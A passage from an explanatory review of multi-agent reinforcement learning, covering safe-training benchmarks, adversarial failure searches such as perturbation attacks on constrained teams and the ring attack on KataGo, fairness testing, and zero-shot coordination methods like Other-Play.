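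They also chose the settings for each task using the same three scores that they then report, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. If 20 settings made no difference, the highest-scoring one would still be expected to score nearly two standard errors above the average. Early stopping, one of the recommended practices, has the same problem. It saves whichever version of the team has the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience during training, so the saved version can't score lower than the final one on that combined score. Early stopping raised robustness by 13.6% on average and the other two scores by less than 3%.

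Li and colleagues ran a better check by applying the settings they had chosen for the ordinary algorithms to ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams. ERNIE's scores rose by 89.4% for cooperation, 65.8% for robustness and 83.0% for resilience, so the settings seem to be useful beyond the algorithms used to choose them. These gains also make it hard to trust any comparison in which researchers tuned their own method more carefully than its rivals.

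### Why shared parameters can hurt

Many multi-agent systems use parameter sharing, in which all agents run the same neural network. Each agent's experience helps train all the others, so training needs less data. In Li and colleagues' study, however, parameter sharing lowered all three scores more often than it raised them.

One reason is that agents with different jobs may need different policies. Suppose again that an urgent delivery raises the reward to 5 when robot 1 goes fast and robot 2 goes slow. Robots with separate networks can learn to do this every time, with no safety cost. If they share a network and observe the same thing, both must take the fast lane with the same probability p, and their expected reward is 3 + p. The cost limit of 1/2 caps p at 0.71, so their expected reward is at most 3.71, and reaching it uses the whole cost limit. Giving each robot an identifying number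 would solve this small problem, but one network would still have to learn both jobs.

Sharing a network can also spread a weakness, because a false observation that makes one agent act badly will do the same to every agent that runs that network. Li and colleagues add that a shared policy trains with teammates that all behave as it does, so it copes poorly when a disturbance makes some of them behave differently.

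Further tests with MAPPO show that the effect of sharing a network depends on the task. In a StarCraft battle between small groups of identical soldiers, the score fell from 18.6 to 11.6 when the agents used separate networks. In the running-robot task, where the agents control different joints, the score rose from 19,273 to 28,280 without sharing. Li and colleagues therefore recommend sharing for similar agents and separate networks for dissimilar ones. Their explanation is not entirely consistent, since they describe the traffic agents as dissimilar when explaining why sharing hurts and as similar when explaining why it helps.

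### A benchmark for safe training

Li and colleagues measured reward, so their results don't show whether a team stayed within a safety limit. Testing that requires a benchmark that measures safety violations separately from reward. Gu and colleagues introduced two such benchmarks in 2021 to test MACPO and its simpler Lagrangian variant, MAPPO-Lagrangian. The better known one, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each agent controls some of the joints of a shared simulated body, such as a four-legged "ant" or a running "half-cheetah", and the agents have to move it forward together.

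The ant moves along a corridor. At each step,

cost = 0 if the torso's height is between 0.2 and 1.0 and it is at least 1.8 metres from the wall

cost = 1 otherwise

The ant incurs a cost when it comes within 1.7 metres of a wall or topples over, and coming that close costs as much as crashing into the wall. The half-cheetah incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends within 9 metres of a moving bomb, but none for touching the corridor walls or falling over. The designers chose these rules, which determine what "safe" means in the results. The costs depend on where the body is after all the agents have acted, so they don't meet the MACPO theorem's condition that each agent's immediate cost depends only on its own action.

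The limits were 0.2 for the ant, 1 for a longer ant with more legs and 5 for the half-cheetah, in episodes of 1,000 steps. If costs are not discounted, a half-cheetah could spend one episode in 200 entirely beside a bomb, avoid the bombs in the rest and still average exactly 5. Such an average would be useless for some kinds of harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* gives the example of a robot arm whose motors can be permanently damaged if they exceed their force limit even once.

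Gu and colleagues compared their two methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with the unconstrained methods MAPPO, HAPPO and IPPO (in which agents learn independently). Their methods brought costs down to almost zero, while the unconstrained ones far exceeded the limits. The constraints usually reduced the reward, and neither constrained method beat HAPPO on any task. But MAPPO-Lagrangian got higher rewards than MAPPO on the ant tasks, so a constraint doesn't always make a team perform worse. It also generally got higher rewards than MACPO, whose costs fell more steadily.

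The unconstrained methods were trained on the original benchmark's rewards, which didn't penalise costs. The comparison therefore shows that these teams don't learn to avoid costs from those rewards alone, but it doesn't test whether a constraint works better than subtracting a penalty from the reward.

The results come from five seeds per method. If one training run in ten produced a dangerous team, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five runs looked safe. Five safe runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. Five seeds can therefore establish a large difference in average cost without ruling out an occasional dangerous team.

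Researchers still use the benchmark. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses its half-cheetah task to test attacks on MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two other safe algorithms.

### Whose fault is a collision?

A single penalty for the whole team doesn't identify which agent should change its behaviour. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots carrying a large payload towards an obstacle. One needs to push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive the same penalty, they may all change course and get stuck.

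Their method first measures the worst violation in an episode, and charges the team only when a violation exceeds the previous worst. If the payload overlaps the obstacle by 0.1 metres, then 0.3, then 0.2, the charges are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which add up to the worst overlap of 0.3. The method then estimates how strongly each robot's action at that step affects the violation, and divides the charge in proportion:

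agent i's cost = number of agents × charge × agent i's share of the total influence

Suppose three agents have influences of 6, 3 and 1. For a charge of 0.2, their costs are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. The average is still 0.2, so the method changes how the cost is divided among the agents without changing the team's total.

Zheng and colleagues report that their method achieved 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe and successful runs as other constrained methods in payload transport, and 50% to 68% more throughput in a traffic task. In a navigation task, the gain in safe successes was 11.1%. The method needs a physics model that lets it calculate the effect of small changes in each action. It also measures only the size of an agent's influence, not its direction, so a robot pushing hard to keep the payload away from the obstacle may receive the largest share of the blame. Because only the worst moment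 counts, a long violation is penalised no more than a brief one of the same depth.

### Does safety survive when the team grows?

A standard neural network accepts an input of fixed size, so a team trained with three agents can't simply add a fourth. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) avoids this problem with a graph neural network. Its method, SS-MARL, represents agents, obstacles and goals as nodes in a graph. Each agent combines messages from nearby nodes into a weighted average, which stays the same size however many neighbours the agent has. The training updates resemble MACPO's but can handle several cost limits at once.

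Each agent had to reach its own goal without colliding. The cost limit was one collision per agent in each 100-step episode. The methods without constraints, MAPPO and InforMARL, instead subtracted a penalty from the reward for each collision. Each cell below gives the average collision cost, then the share of tests in which every agent reached its goal.

| Method | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
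|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL, shared network | 2.06; 100% | 4.11; 93% | 7.00; 3% |
| SS-MARL, separate networks | 3.90; 100% | 6.49; 38% | 8.50; 0% |
| InforMARL | 3.93; 98% | 11.65; 52% | 14.03; 0% |
| MACPO, shared network | 7.72; 87% | 23.52; 0% | 38.20; 0% |
| MACPO, separate networks | 8.04; 10% | 24.98; 0% | 20.03; 0% |
| MAPPO with a penalty | 10.42; 96% | 13.87; 6% | 38.06; 0% |

Du and colleagues state that SS-MARL met its limit with nine agents, which makes sense only if the costs are totals for the team. On that reading, its shared version averaged 0.7 to 0.8 collisions per agent at every team size, while MACPO's shared version rose from 2.6 to 4.2. SS-MARL therefore remained safe as the training task grew, but with nine agents the whole team almost never reached its goals. MACPO did poorly on both safety and reaching goals, despite its strong results in MuJoCo. InforMARL used only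 a penalty but had fewer collisions than MACPO at every team size, so how agents process information may matter as much as how they handle constraints.

Sharing a network helped SS-MARL a great deal, as expected from Li and colleagues' advice on identical agents. With three agents, sharing raised MACPO's success rate from 10% to 87%, but with nine agents it nearly doubled the collisions.

Du and colleagues then took agents trained in a team of three and tested them, without further training, in teams of up to 96. More than 90% of the tests with 96 agents succeeded. Part of the improvement over the nine-agent result may come from the longer episodes, which now lasted 200 steps. The space also grew with the team, so adding agents did not necessarily make it more crowded.

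Safety held up less well than success. Du and colleagues report fewer than 5 collisions per agent with 96 agents, although the team had trained with a limit of 1. Doubling that limit to allow for the longer episodes gives 2, and 5 is still two and a half times as high. SS-MARL had fewer collisions than the two methods it was compared with, but training a small team to stay within a limit evidently doesn't ensure that a large team will. The researchers ran each test 100 times, which gives a good estimate for one trained team but doesn't show how much the result would vary if they trained it again.

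### Violations during learning

Because a crash in a simulator harms nobody, it is easy to judge a method by its final policy and ignore how the agents behaved during training. Gu and colleagues' safe methods, for example, were unsafe early in training. Du and colleagues found that average costs during SS-MARL's training settled around the chosen limit, whether it was 1 or 6. The agents therefore used most of the risk the limit allowed, so a designer who sets a limit of 6 should expect about 6 collisions.

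Learning from fewer interactions is one way to reduce violations. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, including each agent's cost. The agents then train mostly on episodes that the world model generates. The penalty weight on cost, which plays the same role as the Lagrange multiplier λ, still depends on costs measured in actual episodes, so it would respond to the true cost even if the model predicted only half of it everywhere.

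The researchers tested this method, CA-MAMBA, on StarCraft battles with a limit on allied losses and on MuJoCo robots with a speed limit. After the same number of interactions with the simulation, it had lower allied losses than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and loss limit, and won more often in 22. On the median combination, the better of the two older methods needed ten to twenty times as many interactions to match it. In the speed-limit tasks, all three methods ended within the limit, but CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward.

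Meeting the limits in StarCraft was much harder. With this number of interactions, no method met a limit of zero casualties, and CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 less strict limits. Shmueli and Shperberg conclude from further tests that the world model's cost estimates are probably not the obstacle. In one battle, they fixed the weight on cost to equal the weight on reward. The team had less than half the casualties of a team that ignored cost, and it won more often. The learned weight on cost did nearly as well under the zero-casualty limit. When they made the fixed weight five times as high, the agents avoided combat and won no battles. In a speed-limit task with a tighter limit, the learned weight rose too slowly and the agents missed the limit, while agents trained with equal weights met it with no loss of reward.

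## Tests that search for failures

Most of the experiments so far measured how a trained team performs on average, or under disturbances that researchers chose in advance. A failure search keeps the trained policies fixed and looks for the conditions in which they perform worst. Littman's challengers did this in a toy soccer game, and more recent searches have found serious weaknesses in teams and programs with excellent average scores.

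### From a disturbed agent to a hostile opponent

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin and colleagues (2020) disturbed a single agent's observations to try to lower the whole team's reward. Later attacks made more use of how teammates react to one another. Zhu, Jiang and Kong describe two in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, the attacker controls one team member outright and uses it to draw the others into harmful responses. The second, called Wolfpack, disturbs one agent and then the teammates that come to help it.

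In a competitive game, the attacker can be the opponent. Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained adversarial policies, whose only purpose is to make a particular opponent perform badly, against simulated humanoids. The humanoids had learned by self-play, or practice against copies of themselves. They were less capable than people, so their weakness against these policies might only have reflected limited skill.

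### Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, even a superhuman program can lose to an adversary trained to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, while it was searching deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet these adversaries lose to amateurs. The most effective one wins because KataGo misjudges the danger to its own stones when they form a ring. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several other leading programs.

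KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two of their own. They trained new adversaries against each defended version of the program, which they could query but not inspect. The table gives the results for adversaries that used variants of the ring attack. Visits measure how much the program searches before each move, and KataGo needs about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

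| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more known positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary. More search helped the network against the new one, and *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that this adversary won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But the network also had an unrelated flaw that made it give away two stones for no benefit, and an adversary that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 visits.

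In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the defended program's computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness, which tests against the earlier adversaries alone might have missed.

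The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. This hypothesis also matters for cooperative teams, many of which train only with copies of themselves.

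*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network with both convolutional and transformer blocks defends better against a ring-attack adversary than a purely convolutional one. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the KataGo project has also released a transformer network that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither result shows that transformers remove the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed adversary, so a harder test would be an adversary trained against the new network. Making fewer mistakes is not enough to show robustness either, because KataGo was already superhuman when weak players beat it. The professional player Ke Jie said on a livestream that the best programs still have this kind of blind spot, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026),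 though a livestream remark is weak evidence.

### Disturbing teams trained to be safe

An attack that lowers a team's reward is fairly easy to notice, because operators usually monitor the reward. Zhu and colleagues investigated whether small disturbances could make a team less safe while its reward stayed normal.

They tested teams trained with four algorithms that limit safety costs. Two were MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. The third, HASAC-Lag, also puts a price on cost but learns by replaying stored experience. The fourth, WCMASAC, limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the average over all outcomes. The teams worked in three simulated environments:

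- the half-cheetah task from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo
- a task in which two robot hands turn two objects around each other, with a cost of 1 at each step when a particular finger moves outside its permitted range
- a road junction without traffic lights, where the cost rises as vehicles come close to colliding

The attacker in this study can slightly alter what some of the agents observe. The search looks for the joint behaviour by these agents that would harm the team most after their teammates compensate as best they can. The teammates' response matters because cooperative agents often correct for one another. For example, if one vehicle enters the junction too early, another may brake.

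The next table covers the robot hands, which six agents control together. Each cell gives the average reward followed by the average safety cost. In the last two columns, three of the six agents receive false observations from either random noise or the version of the search that aims for high cost.

| Algorithm | Undisturbed | Random noise | Search for high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3; 66.1 | 497.4; 128.8 | 537.6; 129.8 |
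| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 618.7; 0.0 | 597.4; 0.0 | 626.6; 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9; 7.2 | 609.7; 8.1 | 634.9; 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7; 26.9 | 501.9; 46.9 | 552.4; 46.8 |

The search raised the cost for every algorithm, but the average reward never fell below its normal level, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have had no reason to intervene. The small increases in reward mean little, since MACPO's reward had a standard deviation of 67 under this attack.

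Testing with random noise understates the danger in two ways. For MAPPO-Lagrangian and WCMASAC, noise hardly changed the cost, so an engineer who tested these teams only with noise would have missed the weakness. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, noise did as much damage as the search but also lowered the reward, which would make the failure easier to notice than under the search. WCMASAC's result also shows that planning for bad outcomes during training does not necessarily protect a team against false observations, which it may never have met.

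Another version of the search aimed for high reward and ignored cost, but it still made the teams less safe. With three agents disturbed, MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward rose to 653.1 and its cost to 12.9. On the half-cheetah task, this version raised the cost more than any other attack did, for all four algorithms. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) had already reported reward and cost rising together in single agents. This probably happens because a safe team gives up some reward to stay within its limits, so a disturbance that pushes it back towards high reward can also push it towards danger, as the steering fault did with the two robots.

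The important finding from Zhu and colleagues is that several kinds of attack made constrained teams much less safe. They also argue that safety rules can themselves create a weakness, because agents that coordinate to stay within shared limits become more predictable. Their experiments do not test this, since all four algorithms had safety constraints and there was no unconstrained team for comparison. Their attack had a modest advantage over simpler attacks guided by the teams' own critics. With MACPO and three disturbed agents, for example, it reached a cost of 129.8, compared with 122.6 for the best of the simpler attacks.

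As a defence, Zhu and colleagues propose monitoring safety cost as well as reward. An operator could compare the cost predicted by the team's critic with the actual cost, and investigate when the cost rises but the reward looks normal. They also suggest training teams to respond less sharply to small changes in their observations. They tested neither idea. A cost monitor would need its own sensors, since an attacker who can alter the readings it relies on could also hide the violations. It would also alert the operator only after the first violations, which is too late if even one is unacceptable.

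### How the damage grows with the number of agents

Zhu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the damage. If a disturbance lasts for one step, then

added cost ≤ 2m²εLc × (p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here m is the number of disturbed agents, and ε is the largest permitted change to an observation. L measures how sharply an agent's policy can react to such a change, and c measures how strongly one agent can affect the team's cost. The discount factor is γ, and p is the largest possible chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step. Doubling ε doubles the bound, and tripling m multiplies it by nine.

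The square arises because the proof multiplies the worst-case probability that the joint action changes by the most harm such a change could do, and both grow with the number of disturbed agents. The proof assumes that both reach their maximum together, but when one agent's action changes, it is unlikely that all the others change at the same moment.

A more careful count gives a smaller bound from the same assumptions. Let B be c × (p + γ/(1 − γ)), the most that one agent can add to the expected cost by changing its action. A disturbance changes each affected agent's action with probability at most εL, so each agent adds at most εLB, and m agents add at most mεLB. With three agents, this is 3εLB instead of 18εLB. The bound therefore grows linearly with the number of agents, and the square in the larger bound comes only from the way it was proved. The same reasoning removes the square from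 the bound for disturbances that last a whole episode.

The measurements fit the smaller bound better. In the robot-hand task, going from one disturbed agent to three multiplied the added cost by between 1.6 (MACPO) and 3.2 (WCMASAC), far less than the ninefold increase that quadratic growth would give. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so slower growth does not contradict it, but it is a poor basis for predicting that damage will grow with the square of the number of agents. The published bound can also be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, three disturbed agents, ε = 0.06, and L and c both equal to 1, it is at least 107, but the discounted total can never exceed 100 if the cost is at most 1 per step.

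For some teams, the damage peaked at a moderate limit on disturbance size and fell as the limit rose further. A perfect search would never find less damage under a higher limit, because it could still choose a smaller disturbance. The search therefore missed some of the worst cases, and the true worst-case damage may be greater than reported. Zhu and colleagues also chose the disturbed agents at random, and an attacker who picked the most influential ones might do more harm.

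### Searching for unfair episodes

Testers can search for unfairness in the same way. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a fleet of service robots that completes every request while one robot stands idle for the whole episode. Its method searches for episodes in which a trained team's individual rewards are very uneven. An episode counts as a failure if Jain's fairness index for those rewards is at or below a threshold (0.67 in one task and 0.80 in the other two).

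FairTest is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over several generations by keeping the most promising ones and varying them. It works roughly as follows:

1. The trained team runs 7,500 ordinary episodes from random starting conditions.
2. A screening step keeps 1,500 of these. It favours episodes that a separate model predicts to be unfair, and those in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions, since a small change there could alter the outcome.
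3. The algorithm creates variants of the remaining episodes. It may restart an episode from the middle with the agents' positions and speeds slightly changed, or join the beginning of one episode to the end of another that passed through a similar state.
4. The fairness index, the model's prediction and the agents' uncertainty together determine which episodes survive to the next generation.

Each search has three rounds of three generations. A predicted failure counts only if the team produces an unfair result when the episode is run.

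Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents trained with either QMIX or independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns separately. In the navigation task, the agents spread out to cover three landmarks. In the foraging task, they collect food, some of which takes several agents to collect. In the pursuit task, three predators chase a prey, and each earns more reward the closer it stays to the prey. The table gives the average number of failures over ten searches.

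| Task and algorithm | Random testing | Strongest rival | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, IQL | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Navigation, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
| Pursuit, IQL | 883 | 883 | 4,523 |
| Pursuit, QMIX | 433 | 433 | 1,931 |

On average, FairTest found 221% more failures than the best competing method, which was random testing in the pursuit task. Most of the advantage came from the screening step. Without it, the search found 1,046 failures in the pursuit task with IQL, not many more than random testing did.

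Wang and Xie state that every method had the same budget of 18,000 episodes, but they report that FairTest found more than 18,000 failures in the foraging task. They also describe 7,500 starting episodes in each of three rounds, which total 22,500. The budget seems to count only the 1,500 episodes kept in each round and their three generations of variants, which total 18,000. If so, FairTest ran about 40,500 episodes, or 2.25 times as many as its rivals. If the strongest rival had run that many and kept finding failures at the same rate, it would have found more than FairTest in the navigation task (about 1,230 with IQL and 1,660 with QMIX). FairTest would still be well ahead in the other two tasks.

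The number of failures is also a poor measure of their variety, since a search can find the same problem many times. Wang and Xie therefore measured how much of the state space the failures covered. In three of the six comparisons, a rival method that generates unusual starting states found fewer failures but covered more of the space. An engineer who wants to know all the ways a team can be unfair might prefer that method.

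What counts as unfair is also debatable. In the foraging task, one agent is stronger than the other two, so unequal rewards may partly reflect unequal abilities. The result also depends on the period over which rewards are added up. Suppose three robots take turns standing idle, and in each episode the two that work earn 6 each. Every episode has an index of 0.67, which counts as a failure in the foraging task. Over three episodes, however, each robot earns 12, and the index is 1. The longer period is probably the right one if the rewards represent battery wear, but it is less suitable if they represent ambulance cover for three districts, because a district without cover today gains little from having it tomorrow.

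Both studies looked for problems that a good team score can hide. Zhu and colleagues showed directly that a good score can hide problems by measuring reward and cost in the same episodes. The evidence from FairTest is less direct because Wang and Xie counted the unfair episodes and measured their variety but did not report the team's total reward in them. A predator that falls far behind also lowers that total, so some of these episodes might have had low team scores.

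### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures may have been too weak. In the nine rounds of training against KataGo, three adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat. The final adversary beat all of those versions, so the earlier poor results did not show that KataGo had become robust. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies. For the same reason, the later adversary's 4% win rate at 4,096 visits does not prove that KataGo is nearly safe at that level.

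The number of failures found in a search does not indicate how often they will happen in use. Random testing found unfair episodes in about 0.5% of runs in the navigation task, which is an estimate of how common they are under those starting conditions. FairTest's much higher count can't be used to estimate frequency, because the method is designed to concentrate on bad cases. Some of its variants also start from positions and speeds that the team might never reach by itself.

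The strongest searches need a lot of access to the agents and their environment. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the full state and can read the agents' policies and critics. Their search also took about 0.6 seconds per step in the robot-hand task, which may be too slow to attack a real robot that acts many times a second. But the Go adversaries needed only to query the program's network. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds difficult situations for a team without training an adversary or using the gradients of the team's networks.

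The access requirement makes an attack by an outsider less likely, unless the policy has been published or stolen. But a developer already has full access to the team and can use the strongest search available before deployment.

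## Tests with unfamiliar partners and environments

Held-out tests are less adversarial than failure searches and usually report an agent's average score with partners or environments that are new to it. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) points out that papers on generalisation often leave unclear whether the agent is fine-tuned, completely retrained or left unchanged in the new conditions. Most tests with unfamiliar partners allow no further training, so they measure zero-shot coordination. A policy that tolerates noise may still fail these tests when its partner follows a different convention, just as robustness to one kind of disturbance often doesn't carry over to another.

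### Why self-play fails with strangers

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game called Dual Destination. A red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. Red can go up and blue down, or the reverse. Both work equally well, so the agents only have to agree on one.

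Suppose each agent chooses once, and red goes up with probability p and blue with probability q. They succeed with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Suppose that early in training q happens to be 0.45. Red then succeeds 55% of the time by going up and 45% by going down, so it learns to go up more often. Once p is above 1/2, blue does better by going down, so q falls further. The pair ends with red always going up and blue always going down. Another training run, with different chance events, may settle on the opposite. Partners trained together succeed every time, but if red from one run is paired with blue from another, they succeed only half the time on average.

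Researchers measure this with cross-play. If run A produces agents A₁ and A₂, and run B produces B₁ and B₂, then

cross-play score = average over pairs of runs of [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / 2

where J is the expected return. In the one-choice game, the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 0.5.

Jha and colleagues explain why cooperative games suffer more from this than competitive ones. An agent that plays against itself keeps gaining by exploiting its opponent's habits, which supplies new experience. In a cooperative game, once a pair reaches a Nash equilibrium, neither agent gains by trying anything else. (The ring attack on Go programs suggests that self-play can leave blind spots in competitive games too.)

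Coordinating with unfamiliar partners gets harder as the number of agents grows. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a task in which four agents must reach four different destinations, which can be assigned in 24 ways. If four agents from separate training runs each head for a fixed destination, the chance that all four destinations differ is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. Teams trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with their own partners and 77 in cross-play, where agents are paired with partners from other runs.

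### Removing arbitrary conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) starts with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They get a reward only if they choose the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play learn to choose one of the nine, but agents from separate training runs choose the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average reward of 0.11. If both chose the tenth lever, they would get 0.9 every time.

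Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to the odd lever. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the game unchanged. Here, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. In every training episode, each agent then sees the game under its own random relabelling, so "lever 3" for one agent is probably not "lever 3" for the other. The agents

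maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all relabellings φ

where φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling. Any of the nine equal levers now earns 1/9 on average and the odd one still earns 0.9.

The method helps only if the game has an option that the relabelling leaves unchanged. In the one-choice version of Dual Destination, swapping up and down is a symmetry, and the Other-Play score is 1/2 whatever p and q are. The designer also has to know the symmetries. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the original proof that Other-Play is optimal as informal. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, object that people often follow conventions from habit and past experience, even when symmetry would single out another choice. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded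 Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, go beyond removing conventions by training agents to direct their visual attention to the same prominent objects. Unfamiliar partners can share that signal because it comes from the scene, and using it improved coordination with them.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about a card's colour or rank. They can also read meaning into each other's moves, which allows private conventions to develop. Agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with the partners they trained with but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as "play your second".

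Other-Play, which randomly relabels the colours, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Training agents to also predict whether a card is playable raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Agents could still form private conventions that relabelling does not disrupt, such as using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The study was small, but both agents played the same 20 decks, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 and worse on 3. The self-play agent did poorly with people even though it averaged 20.99 points with agents from other runs that differed only in their random seed, so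 good cross-play between agents trained with the same method doesn't ensure good play with people.

### Training with varied partners

An agent can learn to cope with many conventions instead of avoiding them. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which trains several self-play agents with different seeds and saves copies of each at several points during training. The early copies stand in for unskilled partners. A new agent then trains with this fixed population and learns the policy that does best on average with its members. In Dual Destination, such a population would contain both conventions, so the new agent could learn to watch its partner and take the other square.

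Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play in a version of Overcooked, in which two cooks in a small kitchen make and deliver soups for a shared reward. Its agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with either unfamiliar agents or people. They also outscored agents trained with a model of human players, and people strongly preferred them as partners.

The result depends on which partners the population contains. In the four-destination task, Fictitious Co-Play scored only 236 in cross-play. Kang and colleagues therefore create variety deliberately by penalising partners for entering a chosen state, such as a particular square, so that they have to find another way to do the task. The main agent then trains with these partners and with copies of itself, and scored 957.

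### Inferring the partner's type

A single policy that does reasonably well with all partners may adapt poorly to any one of them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game to show why adaptation matters. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters to Bob. Bob earns 1 for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and can pass for 0. The number is revealed after each round.

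If each letter stands for a different number, Alice may be using any of 24 codes. A random guess earns 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2 on average, so Bob should pass at first. Once Bob has learned what "A" means, it can guess correctly whenever "A" comes up again, and after learning three letters it can work out the fourth. A fixed code would work only with partners who happened to use the same one.

Ad hoc teamwork is the study of agents that join teammates they don't know. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem in 2005 and Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists its main assumptions: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the learner has no control over its teammates, and the teammates are trying to cooperate. The last assumption excludes the hacked teammates of the Byzantine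 games. Zero-shot coordination in its original form is narrower, because the partners have also prepared to work with strangers and the agent's policy is fixed before they meet.

Ni and colleagues first group a population of partners by how well they play together:

similarity of A and B = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

If two pairs each earn 100 by themselves but each mixed pair earns only 20, their similarity is 40/200, or 0.2, and they probably belong in different groups. The method trains a specialist policy for each group. During play, a network infers the partner's intentions from the partner's behaviour, and the agent switches to the specialist for the closest group. In the signalling game, this did about as well as one general policy when the population was small, and better as the population grew.

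People may also change their approach during an episode. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) update the agent's estimate of its partner's type at every step by comparing the partner's actual moves with those predicted for each type. Their method allows for a limited number of changes per episode. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) handle a partner that is sometimes out of sight by estimating where it is and what it tends to do.

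Sriraman and colleagues point out that an agent that always adapts will follow its partner into a poor convention even if the partner could have switched to a better one. Their method trains the agent with partners that can follow some conventions but not others, so the agent learns to test what a partner can do before deciding whether to lead or follow.

### Varying the environment

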